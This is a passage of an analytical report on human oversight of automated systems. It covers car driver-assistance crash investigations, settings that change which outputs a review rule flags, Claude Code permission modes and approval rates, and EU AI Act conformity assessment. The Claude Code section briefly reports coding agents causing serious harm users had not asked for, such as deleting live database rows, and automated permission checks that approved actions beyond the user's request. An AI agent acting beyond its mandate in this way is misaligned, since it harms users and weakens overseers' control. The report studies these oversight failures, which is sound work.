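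The driver was the only real safeguard against hitting a stopped car. Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 miles per hour, because signs and bridges could trigger false alarms. The owner's manual did not mention this. The separate emergency braking system was switched on but did not request braking, and Ford told investigators that it would not have expected the system to do so in those conditions. Overseers who don't know which situations the system leaves to them cannot decide when to pay most attention.

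The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. It listed the system's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing cause, along with the Honda's position, which may have resulted from its driver's drinking.

A week later in Philadelphia, another driver using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars, killing both their drivers. She was impaired by alcohol and driving at 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone. The camera had recorded her looking ahead, but its one photograph showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a test driver in the same position with a phone. When he looked at the phone, the software recorded him looking through the windscreen.

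Ford responded that NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KTVZ reports. This is compatible with NTSB's criticism, which is about the design. The timer reset as Ford intended, so the software would have passed a test that checked only whether it met its specification. NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars detect repeated short distractions and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone.

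Investigators nearly had much less information about the San Antonio crash. Ford learned of it two weeks later from an online forum, and the car's main BlueCruise recorder had saved nothing about it. US rules do not require cars to record whether partial automation was on. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving partial automation, but only those they hear about. Tesla, whose cars send crash data automatically, filed 2,439 reports from July 2021 to December 2025, about 85% of the total. The high count reflects this data connection more than how Tesla's drivers compare with Ford's.

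### The Autopilot recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, looked for patterns across hundreds of crashes. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports its findings on Tesla's Autopilot, which steers within a lane and adjusts the car's speed to traffic. The driver had to supervise Autopilot constantly, and the system checked this mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel, which can show that someone is holding the wheel but not where they are looking.

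NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. It set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was inconclusive. In 211 of the remaining 579, the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. For 109 of these, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before the crash. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and for at least ten in 19 of those. Where the records showed the driver's response, 82% had braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had still met Autopilot's criteria for paying attention.

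The crash file shows that the monitoring repeatedly let drivers remain inattentive, on every version of Tesla's hardware. Like the EDPS's cases of failed oversight, the file cannot give a failure rate. If drivers noticed 9,990 of 10,000 hazards in time, it would contain only the other ten.

It also shows that an override can itself be the mistake. In 55 crashes, drivers appear to have unknowingly switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car going. Forty-three of these cars crashed within five seconds. A simple log would record each case as a human intervention. In a fatal crash in Texas, NTSB found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

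Autopilot's response to driver intervention was part of the problem. The system resisted small steering corrections and then switched its steering off, while the competing systems that NHTSA tested paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Autopilot's behavior discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

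In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and fixed them with a software update that added checks on drivers using the automatic steering, including away from motorways and near traffic controls. According to the recall notice quoted by Teslarati, drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would lose access to the automatic steering.

Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of cars with the update and concerns from the agency's own tests. In one test, investigators covered the driver-facing camera and could find no difference in when warnings began before and after the update, according to the letter quoted in PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Part of the remedy took effect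 only if the owner opted in, and the driver could easily reverse it, so driver supervision could differ between cars with the same update.

By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure does not measure drivers' attention. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the remedy works. The 20 crashes show that it did not prevent every crash of the kind it was meant to address, but they do not show whether such crashes became rarer. To find out, NHTSA would need reliable crash rates per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update. Tesla's automatic reports mostly cover crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021. Tesla also released other updates outside the recall, which makes it harder to isolate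 the effect of the recall update.

In September 2026, a Democratic member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on misuse of Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also needs supervision, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). In a separate investigation of Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, NHTSA found crashes in which the system did not detect that its cameras were impaired or alerted the driver too late. Better driver monitoring would help in such cases only if the driver was watching the road herself instead of waiting for an alert.

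### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Cover many ordinary decisions | Seldom show which outputs were wrong |
| Accident investigations | Reconstruct how oversight failed | Leave out the occasions when it worked |
| Before-and-after studies | Show changes over months of real work | Mix the tool's effect with other changes |

The investigations also exposed a weakness that the logs alone could not show, since a log records whatever the monitoring system counts as attention, even if the driver is not paying attention. Ford's software recorded both drivers as looking at the road or attentive shortly before they crashed. A benefits office that logged "document opened" as proof of review would likewise count files that caseworkers opened but did not read, and approval records from coding agents have the same problem.

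An investigation can find such a flaw from a single case, but learning how common it is takes other data. Once NTSB had discovered the 0.2-second reset, Ford could in principle record how often drivers in ordinary traffic look away for ten of 30 seconds without an alert. Crash rates can show whether the system makes driving safer overall. NTSB cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, which found that Nissan and BMW models with partial automation did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

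Before-and-after studies would be easier to interpret if organisations introduced changes in stages. The four Polish centres all started using AI within three weeks of each other, just before the country suspended its screening programme, so there was no centre without AI in which to measure the effect of the suspension alone. Tesla's recall likewise covered every car with Autopilot. An office with six teams could introduce a new review threshold in one team each month, in random order, and have a senior colleague recheck a sample of decisions from all six. Comparing teams with and without the threshold in the same month would help separate its effect from that of a change in the benefit rules, which would affect every team at once.

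## How user settings change the oversight a system receives

A setting that seems to affect only the model's output can also change what a person reviews. An office may never notice this, whereas it knows that moving its review threshold changes oversight. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) tested eight configurations of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 1,200 questions that members of the UK Parliament had asked the Prime Minister between 1997 and 2008. The model had to assign each question to one of 21 policy topics, and Yorke compared its answers with labels from human coders.

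The default configuration gave the model descriptions of the topics, a coding rule and six examples, and asked only for a label. The other configurations changed part of this, for instance by leaving out the examples, naming the historical period or asking the model to reason step by step first. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

### One review rule, eight configurations

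UK government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to human reviewers, and Yorke applied a simple rule of this kind to every configuration. A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Yorke's procedure scored each output by the highest probability of any valid topic code at one chosen position. The rule flagged every output that scored below 0.99, which was between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, depending on the configuration.

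The table compares the default configuration with the step-by-step reasoning configuration, which had the fewest flags. A label is counted as wrong if it differs from the human coders' label, and the numbers of outputs are calculated from Yorke's percentages.

| | Default | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Outputs flagged, out of 1,200 | 432 | 11 |
| Wrong outputs in total | 365 | 378 |
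| Wrong outputs among those flagged | 239 | 6 |
| Share of wrong outputs a reviewer would see | 65% | Under 2% |

Even a reviewer who recognised every mistake she saw could correct only six of the 378 under step-by-step reasoning. Yorke tested no reviewers, so these shares are upper limits on what people would catch. Someone reading 432 outputs might well miss many of the 239.

Part of the difference probably comes from how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasons before it answers, the chosen position can fall before the final answer, and the score may then have little to do with the model's confidence in its label. Under step-by-step reasoning, nearly every score was close to 1, including those for labels the human coders disagreed with. Yorke therefore does not conclude that reasoning makes models more confident.

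An office could make the same mistake without knowing it, though. Suppose the benefits office sets its system to reason before recommending but keeps the old review rule. The system's accuracy in tests barely changes, but the caseworker's queue shrinks from hundreds of files to a handful. Her manager may well conclude that the system has become more certain.

The settings also changed which questions the model got wrong. Labels differed across configurations for 24.3% of the questions, and 17.9% were right under some configurations and wrong under others. When Yorke reran the default five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels on average, whereas the default and each alternative disagreed on 5.0% to 11.6%. The reruns came five months later, and the model may have changed by then. A caseworker who has learned the typical mistakes of one configuration may therefore have to learn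 new ones after a settings change, even if accuracy stays the same.

A person who reviews only the cases where several configurations disagree will miss the errors that all of them share. On 191 questions, all eight configurations gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. The reviewer would not have seen these questions, which account for more than half of the default configuration's mistakes.

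Yorke also read 37 UK and EU documents that set requirements for public bodies' use of AI. They call for testing and human oversight, but do not consistently call for organisations to report how changing the configuration affects what goes to review. The experiment covers one task and one model, so the range from 0.9% to 41.0% should not be expected elsewhere. It still shows that an accuracy figure cannot replace checking the review queue.

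### What Claude Code users choose

Yorke chose the configurations in that experiment, but users ordinarily choose their own. Anthropic has published detailed data on the settings people choose in Claude Code. Coding agents are usually not high-risk systems under the AI Act, so the data show how people use settings but don't measure compliance with Article 14.

In manual mode, the user approves most commands and file edits, while auto mode uses an automated check. Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation also describes other levels of control. In plan mode, the agent proposes a plan and normally edits nothing until the user approves it. Another mode bypasses nearly all permission prompts. Users can also write rules that allow or block particular commands.

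Other coding agents offer similar choices. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex asks for permission only when an action would leave a restricted area, Devin asks users to approve a plan and later the resulting code, and Copilot's command-line tool lets users list tools to allow or deny.

The figures that Anthropic published in August 2026 are percentages of different things, which is easy to overlook.

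| What users did | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the agent's request | 97% | Permission prompts |
| Rejected the agent's plan | 39% | Plans presented for approval |
| Had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
| Had bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% | Users |
| Started with prompts bypassed | 25% | Interactive sessions |

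A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer, which can do anything from listing files to deleting them. Most of the rules were broad. Five per cent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. The share with such a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

These rules affect the approval rate because people can only approve or reject the prompts they still see. Suppose a developer rejects three of 100 prompts, an approval rate of 97%. She then writes a rule that removes 80 harmless prompts. If she rejects the same three among the remaining 20, her approval rate falls to 85%, although her judgement is no better. If her rule is too broad and also removes the three she would have rejected, her approval rate rises to 100%, and three bad commands run without anyone seeing them.

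Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of prompts. The change in this share by August is hard to interpret. Users may have grown less careful, but the mix of users, their rules and the agent's commands could also have changed.

A plan covers a whole task, so a developer reviews one plan where she might otherwise face dozens of prompts. Plans are also written for people to read, and they concern the decisions users tend to keep for themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

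Even so, the 39% rejection rate may include many ordinary requests for revision as well as serious faults, because the option for rejecting a plan also lets the user tell the agent what to change. A sound plan also doesn't guarantee that every step will follow it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn against assuming that it does.

### From approving to interrupting

Users also change their settings as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time.

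Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around ten sessions interrupted about 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people catch the agent's mistakes. Anthropic had its model sort the reasons for interrupting, and the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody counted the mistakes that users let pass. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks,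 which need more human input, and that the default settings pushed newcomers toward approving each action.

The experienced users were also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Some may have preferred auto-approval from the start. The average rate of auto-approval can rise because people change their habits or because the more cautious ones use the product less.

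Human involvement also seems to decrease as tasks get harder. For agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. A model estimated these percentages from partial records, and Anthropic treats them as upper limits.

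Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action. Spain's AESIA recommends the opposite for high-risk uses. Anthropic sells the agent and gains if it runs with fewer interruptions, but its users' behaviour suggests that many people would try to get around such a requirement. Software is also unusually easy to check afterwards because a developer can run the code, while a caseworker has no similar way to test whether a refusal was right.

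### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

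The result agrees with Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, in which the automated check caught many more dangerous commands than people did. But the researchers in that experiment controlled what people saw, whereas users in the flagged sessions chose their own mode, possibly according to the work. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If users followed this advice, the most dangerous work would have ended up in manual mode.

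As a hypothetical example, suppose serious harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions that touch live systems and in 1% of the others, whichever mode the user chose. If 59% of the manual sessions and 16% of the auto mode sessions touched live systems, the overall rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%, the same as Anthropic found, even though both modes gave equal protection. That is a large imbalance, so this kind of selection may explain only part of the gap. Selection could also make manual mode look safer than it would be for other users, if careful people prefer to approve commands themselves.

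Differences in flagging could also distort the comparison. For example, each mode could have 10,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious harm. If the monitoring flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would again be 6.3% and 2.4%. Nobody can rule this out without knowing what share of all sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode.

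"Manually approved" may also overstate how much users reviewed. In manual mode, the agent follows user rules that allow broad classes of commands, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules and has the check review those commands too. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that no person saw. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions a user had approved at a prompt. The 6.3% is a useful measure of manual mode as people had configured it, but it is weak evidence of how well they read the prompts.

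*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), an outside test of three coding agents, found that their automated checks wrongly approved many actions that went beyond the user's request, mostly where nobody had stated the limits explicitly.

### A new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, except where the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Developers who had never opened the settings stopped approving each command, and they only had to read a notice for the change to take effect.

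Business customers on the Enterprise plan and those using Claude Code through cloud providers came later. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, current versions started in auto mode on every plan in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. But sessions start in manual mode for organisations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators can switch auto mode off for a whole organisation or make it everyone's default, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees.

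The change makes the earlier usage data a poor guide to present behaviour. It also changed who uses manual mode. In February, manual mode included everyone who had never thought about which mode to use. Now most of its users chose it or have an employer who did. If a study next year finds that people in manual mode reject more dangerous commands than the testers did, the reason may be that inattentive users have left manual mode, rather than that prompts have become easier to judge.

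A single session can also include more than one configuration. Users can change modes with a keyboard shortcut, and when the agent asks to run a command, they can approve it and switch to auto mode in one step. An evaluator who records only the starting mode would count everything after that switch as manually approved.

### Why nobody can test every configuration

If the benefits office's system had ten settings with three possible values each, it would have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, configurations. Testing a caseworker with 29 inserted errors in each configuration would take more than 1.7 million errors.

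Software engineers have a partial solution, based on the observation that most faults depend on only a few settings. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) examined failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. According to LogiGear Magazine's reprint of their article, *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as a file name that was too long, caused about 40% of the web server's failures, and two values together caused another 30%. Three or fewer values accounted for almost 90% of the server's failures.

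A tester can choose configurations so that every pair of values from different settings occurs together at least once. With four settings of three values each, nine of the 81 possible configurations are enough.

| Test | Review threshold | Recommendation, relative to the evidence | Documents | Notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | Above | Open | All |
| 2 | 70 | Beside | Collapsed | Muted |
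| 3 | 70 | Below | Summary only | Urgent only |
| 4 | 90 | Above | Collapsed | Urgent only |
| 5 | 90 | Beside | Summary only | All |
| 6 | 90 | Below | Open | Muted |
| 7 | None | Above | Summary only | Muted |
| 8 | None | Beside | Open | Urgent only |
| 9 | None | Below | Collapsed | All |

Any two columns of the table contain all nine combinations of their values. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, so there are 405 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair, so the number of tests stays small. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that the smallest possible number is generally unknown, but *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives it as 14 for ten settings with three values each.

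Testing every pair of values takes 14 tests instead of 59,049, and that may be all the office needs to check that the software doesn't crash. These tests can still miss faults that depend on three or more settings, which were about 30% of the faults in the web server. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 27 tests, which is still manageable for a computer.

Even 14 configurations are a lot to test with people. One run per configuration may be enough to show whether a program crashes, but one caught error is very little evidence of how reliably a caseworker catches errors. Giving her 29 inserted errors in each of the 14 configurations would take 406 errors, or more than two and a half years at three a week. She would also learn from the early configurations and do better in the later ones. The office could use a separate group for each configuration, but with 20 caseworkers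 per group it would need 280 people, and more if it wants separate results for new recruits.

The results would also be hard to interpret. Suppose detection is 60% in most of the 14 configurations and 35% in one. The cause could be a single value in that configuration or any of its 45 pairs of values. The tests also cannot separate the effects of the individual settings. Each setting with three values has two effects to estimate, the difference between the first value and each of the others. Ten settings therefore have 20 effects, which with the starting level makes 21 unknowns for only 14 results. Covering arrays are good at revealing that a fault exists, but an office that wants to know how much each setting affects detection needs more configurations, chosen for that purpose.

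People's performance may depend on many settings at once. For example, if each of the ten settings has one inconvenient value that multiplies the caseworker's detection rate by 0.9, two of these values would reduce a rate of 80% to 65%, and all ten would reduce it to 28%. A small test might not distinguish the drop to 65% from chance. A set of 14 configurations that covers every pair of values may not include the configuration with all ten inconvenient values. The tester could add it by hand, but only if she already knew which values were inconvenient.

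Some settings make testing simpler. If a session runs with prompts bypassed, nobody has to measure how well the user reads prompts.

### When users choose their own settings

If testers assign the settings, even a perfect test of every configuration may not show how well oversight works when users choose their own, because the people who choose a setting may differ from those who don't. Suppose half of an office's caseworkers are careful and half are hurried, and that approving files in batches lowers everyone's detection rate by ten percentage points.

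| Detection rate | Approves files singly | Approves files in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Careful caseworkers | 80% | 70% |
| Hurried caseworkers | 40% | 30% |

A test that assigned the setting at random would find 60% for single approval and 50% for batch approval. If caseworkers choose the setting themselves, the results depend on who chooses batches. If only the hurried ones do, the recorded figures would be 80% for single approval and 30% for batch approval, which makes batch approval look five times as harmful as it is. If only the careful ones do, perhaps because they are experienced and confident, the figures would be 40% for single approval and 70% for batch approval, and batch approval would appear to help.

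These comparisons are all correct, but they are useful for different questions. Claimants whose files go to the hurried group care about the 30% detection rate. A manager deciding whether to forbid batch approval needs the ten-point difference, because forbidding it would raise the hurried caseworkers' detection rate from 30% to 40%, not to 80%. A provider that tested randomly assigned volunteers would have measured the effect of batch approval correctly, but would not know what detection rate to expect in an office where caseworkers choose whether to use it.

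Real users can differ greatly. In its study of 400,000 sessions, Anthropic had a model rate how expert each user seemed at the task. A novice's prompt led to about five actions by the agent, and an expert's prompt led to about 12, with five times as much text. Experts may therefore have far more to check after each prompt, but they may be better at checking it. Adjusting for expertise would help an evaluator compare settings, but records rarely contain everything that influences a user's choice of setting, such as how tired the user is or how serious a mistake would be.

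Randomising the default gets around much of this without taking the choice away. The office gives half of its caseworkers single approval as the starting setting and the other half batch approval, at random, and lets everyone change it. Suppose 30% of the first group and 80% of the second end up approving in batches, and inserted errors show detection rates of 57% and 52%. The default has cost five points. Since it changed the behaviour of only half the caseworkers (80% minus 30%), the effect on those it changed is

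(57 − 52) ÷ (0.80 − 0.30) = 10 percentage points.

Comparing people by the default they started with works if the default affects detection only by changing which setting people use, and if nobody picks a setting just because it isn't the default. The comparison has to include everyone under their original default, because leaving out those who switched would reintroduce selection bias.

Anthropic's change of default could have provided similar evidence if the company had given the new default to a random half of users at first. Because the Enterprise plan switched later than the others, an evaluator could still get weaker evidence by comparing how harm changed after 14 August on that plan and on the plans that switched that day. This comparison would account for lasting differences between the two groups of customers, but not for anything else that changed for only one of them.

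Randomly assigning the default provides no information about people who would use the same setting anyway. In the example, 30% of caseworkers approve in batches even when they have to turn on that option themselves. They may be the most skilled people in the office or the most overworked, and the only way to find out is to insert errors into the batches they approve.

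## How a configurable system can be certified

Providers have to assess a high-risk system before they sell it, without knowing which settings their clients will choose. For example, a recruitment tool might score each job applicant from 0 to 100 and draft a rejection for everyone below a cut-off. Each client sets its own cut-off and decides which rejections a recruiter reviews before they go out. The provider has to declare that people can oversee the tool effectively, and this declaration also covers client settings it may never have tried.

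### What a conformity assessment examines

For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and welfare benefits, the provider assesses its own system through a procedure called internal control, set out in the European Commission's *Article 43*. The provider checks its quality management system and compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its development process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation, then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the company issues a certificate, although people loosely call this process "certifying" the tool.

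Biometric systems face a stricter rule. Their providers can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, common specifications from the Commission. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. If there is no standard, a face recognition provider therefore needs an outside assessor, while the recruitment provider still decides for itself what effective oversight means. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, did not change these rules. It changed only the paragraph on AI in regulated products, which go through the assessment required by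 their own product law.

The technical documentation is the main evidence. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires it to describe the user interface and assess which oversight measures Article 14 calls for. It must also include signed and dated test reports and the metrics the provider used for accuracy, robustness and "compliance with other relevant requirements". Human oversight is one of those requirements, so an authority could read this as requiring measured results. But the annex doesn't expressly require a test with people, and a provider might describe only the override button in the entry on oversight.

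### When a new setting needs a new assessment

If a client raises the cut-off from 50 to 70 and stops reviewing most rejections, whether the original assessment still covers the tool depends first on the tool's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines this as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as set out in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider that advertises freely adjustable cut-offs has arguably made them part of the intended purpose, even if its instructions recommend a narrow range.

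The provider can also set conditions in the instructions. *Article 13*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the oversight measures and any changes the provider determined in advance. For example, they might allow cut-offs from 40 to 60 and at most 60 reviews per recruiter per day. A client that went outside these limits would breach its duty to follow the instructions, but would not necessarily have created a new system legally.

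For that, the change has to be a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, explains that a change qualifies if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modifies the intended purpose. Since human oversight is among those requirements, an unforeseen setting that undermines it could qualify. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which helps to interpret the Act, goes further and includes changes that "may affect" compliance. Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture, so it offers little guidance on user settings.

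A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current client will use the result. If the client made the modification, the client becomes the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25*, and the original company stops being the provider of that system. The original company must still help, and since the Omnibus this expressly includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Even so, a retailer's personnel department that substantially modified a system by changing its settings would have to assess software it did not write.

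CERRE discusses a very similar case, in which a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to evaluate its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification. In a milder variant, the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off through the vendor's configuration interface. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same, and CERRE leaves open whether it is a substantial modification. CERRE lists changes to human oversight arrangements among those that could affect compliance. The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still pending when the paper came out in June 2026.

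Whether a client can change a setting without a new assessment depends partly on which settings the provider's first assessment covers. If the provider plans for every cut-off from 0 to 100, any value a client chooses will have been foreseen. Planning only for 50 is less work for the provider, but clients who want another value may have to carry out an assessment themselves. Providers therefore have a reason to include many settings in their plans but test few of them. The Act counters this most clearly for systems that keep learning after sale. Their predetermined changes do not count as substantial modifications, but the documentation has to explain how the system will stay compliant as it changes. This safeguard would cover a client's change to a cut-off only under a generous reading of the rules, because the system is not learning when a client changes the value.

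A client can also make a large change in small steps, for example by raising its cut-off by two points a month, from 50 to 70 in ten months. CERRE suggests that authorities could periodically check whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, though it is concerned about the extra work. A setting's effect can also change while its value stays the same. In CERRE's hospital example, a ward monitor sets its alarm thresholds using surgical risk scores from another vendor's tool, and it may become less accurate when that vendor recalibrates the tool. Similarly, if the recruitment provider updated its model so that scores fell by five points on average, a cut-off of 50 would reject more people than before.

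The CERRE paper argues for keeping routine updates outside the regime, so that providers are not discouraged from improving their systems. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from that reading, gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to, although its author alone is responsible for the paper. The argument is reasonable for a bug fix but weaker for a setting that decides whether a person sees a rejection at all.

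### Checklists and tests with people

The provider needs a way to show that oversight works under whichever settings the assessment covers. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two extremes of testing for this in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. At one extreme, an assessor uses a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that someone has told overseers about automation bias. At the other, the assessor has overseers work with the system for a set time and records whether they notice wrong outputs, override them correctly and intervene when necessary. The checklist takes little effort, but a system can satisfy every item even if its overseers fail to catch any errors.

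*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into concrete checks and labels each one as a process control or an empirical test. The checks for technical robustness include several tests, such as stress tests and simulated attacks, but all seven checks for human oversight are controls, such as confirming that an operator can take over at any time. Two others confirm that users can adapt the system's behaviour to their preferences and switch AI functions on or off. A configurable tool would easily pass these two checks, although the same settings might let a client weaken its oversight.

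Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a much longer checklist for recruitment tools, with 94 items and 488 guiding questions. They developed it with the compliance and software teams of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One question is what information helps overseers interpret the system's outputs, and the suggested evidence is the output of explanation techniques. This would document that an explanation exists, but not whether a recruiter who reads it recognises a bad score. The toolkit includes a worked example for an abstract system, and its developers leave empirical evaluation to future work.

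An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the conformity assessment of each high-risk application should have to include randomised trials of whether and how human oversight can work there. Its author had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The article argued that if oversight could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy the system in its current form. Legislators did not adopt the proposed requirement for trials.

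The case for a duty to test is strong in recruitment because the people harmed by errors cannot see them. A rejected applicant doesn't know that the tool misread her diploma, and the client never meets the person it should have interviewed. Neither is likely to complain, so the provider loses little by not testing.

Langer, Lazar and Baum raise three practical objections to tests with people. The first is cost. If 40 recruiters each review 100 drafted rejections at three minutes apiece, the test takes 200 hours and costs €8,000 at €40 an hour, plus the pay of whoever designs and analyses the study. A provider with 300 clients can afford this, but a start-up with three may struggle. These figures are for one configuration, and testing a covering array of 14 configurations would take 2,800 hours.

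Results from one setting may also not apply in another. Recruiters who notice a misread diploma in applications for shop work may overlook one in applications for nursing, and Langer, Lazar and Baum expect the skills that oversight requires to differ between settings. They suggest that requirements may have to rest more on meta-analyses, which combine many studies, than on any one provider's trial. Meta-analyses would help answer general questions, such as whether people should decide before they see the score, but would not show how well a client's own recruiters do with this tool.

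Retesting is the third difficulty. If the provider updates the tool every month and repeats the whole test each time, it needs 2,400 recruiter hours a year for a single configuration. EU product rules already limit this burden. According to CERRE, the Commission's Blue Guide on those rules says nobody has to repeat tests on aspects that a substantial modification did not affect. The provider could skip the test after changing the colour of a menu and repeat it after changing how the tool explains its scores. It would need to justify the distinction, since small changes to a screen can affect what people notice.

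Langer, Lazar and Baum propose combining the two methods, for instance by testing with people where a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A tool with a working override button, a training course and a complete log would pass all the relevant checks even if its recruiters approved everything. It would be safer to decide whether a test is necessary based on the possible harm. The checklist could then be used before any test to confirm quickly that basic features exist, which would avoid spending 200 hours testing recruiters who lack permission to override.

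### Five approaches to one recruitment tool

A provider that accepts the cost of testing still has to choose what to test. In a hypothetical example, each client receives 1,000 applications, and one in ten of the rejections the tool drafts is wrong because the tool misread the application. Recruiters catch 60% of the errors in the files they review, but only 40% when they have to review 700.

| Client | Cut-off | Rejections a recruiter reviews | Wrong rejections drafted | Caught | Sent out |
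|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 50 | All 400 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Large retailer | 70 | All 700 | 70 | 28 | 42 |
| Logistics company | 70 | The 200 closest to the cut-off, 35 of them wrong | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| Call centre | 70 | None | 70 | 0 | 70 |

All four clients use the same software. There are at least five ways to decide what an assessment of it should cover.

| Approach | What the assessor tests | What a pass guarantees | Use on AI systems so far |
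|---|---|---|---|
| Certify the default | Recruiters working with the original settings | Performance at those settings | Researchers test single configurations, but the AI Act does not expressly require it |
| Certify the weakest permitted configuration | Recruiters working with the settings that make oversight hardest | At least that performance at every permitted setting | An idea from engineering, still a proposal for human oversight |
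| Certify locked limits | The software, under many combinations of settings | A required step always happens, or a forbidden action never does | Regulators approve driver assistance systems partly on this basis |
| Certify classes of configuration | Recruiters in each class | Performance within the class | A proposal |
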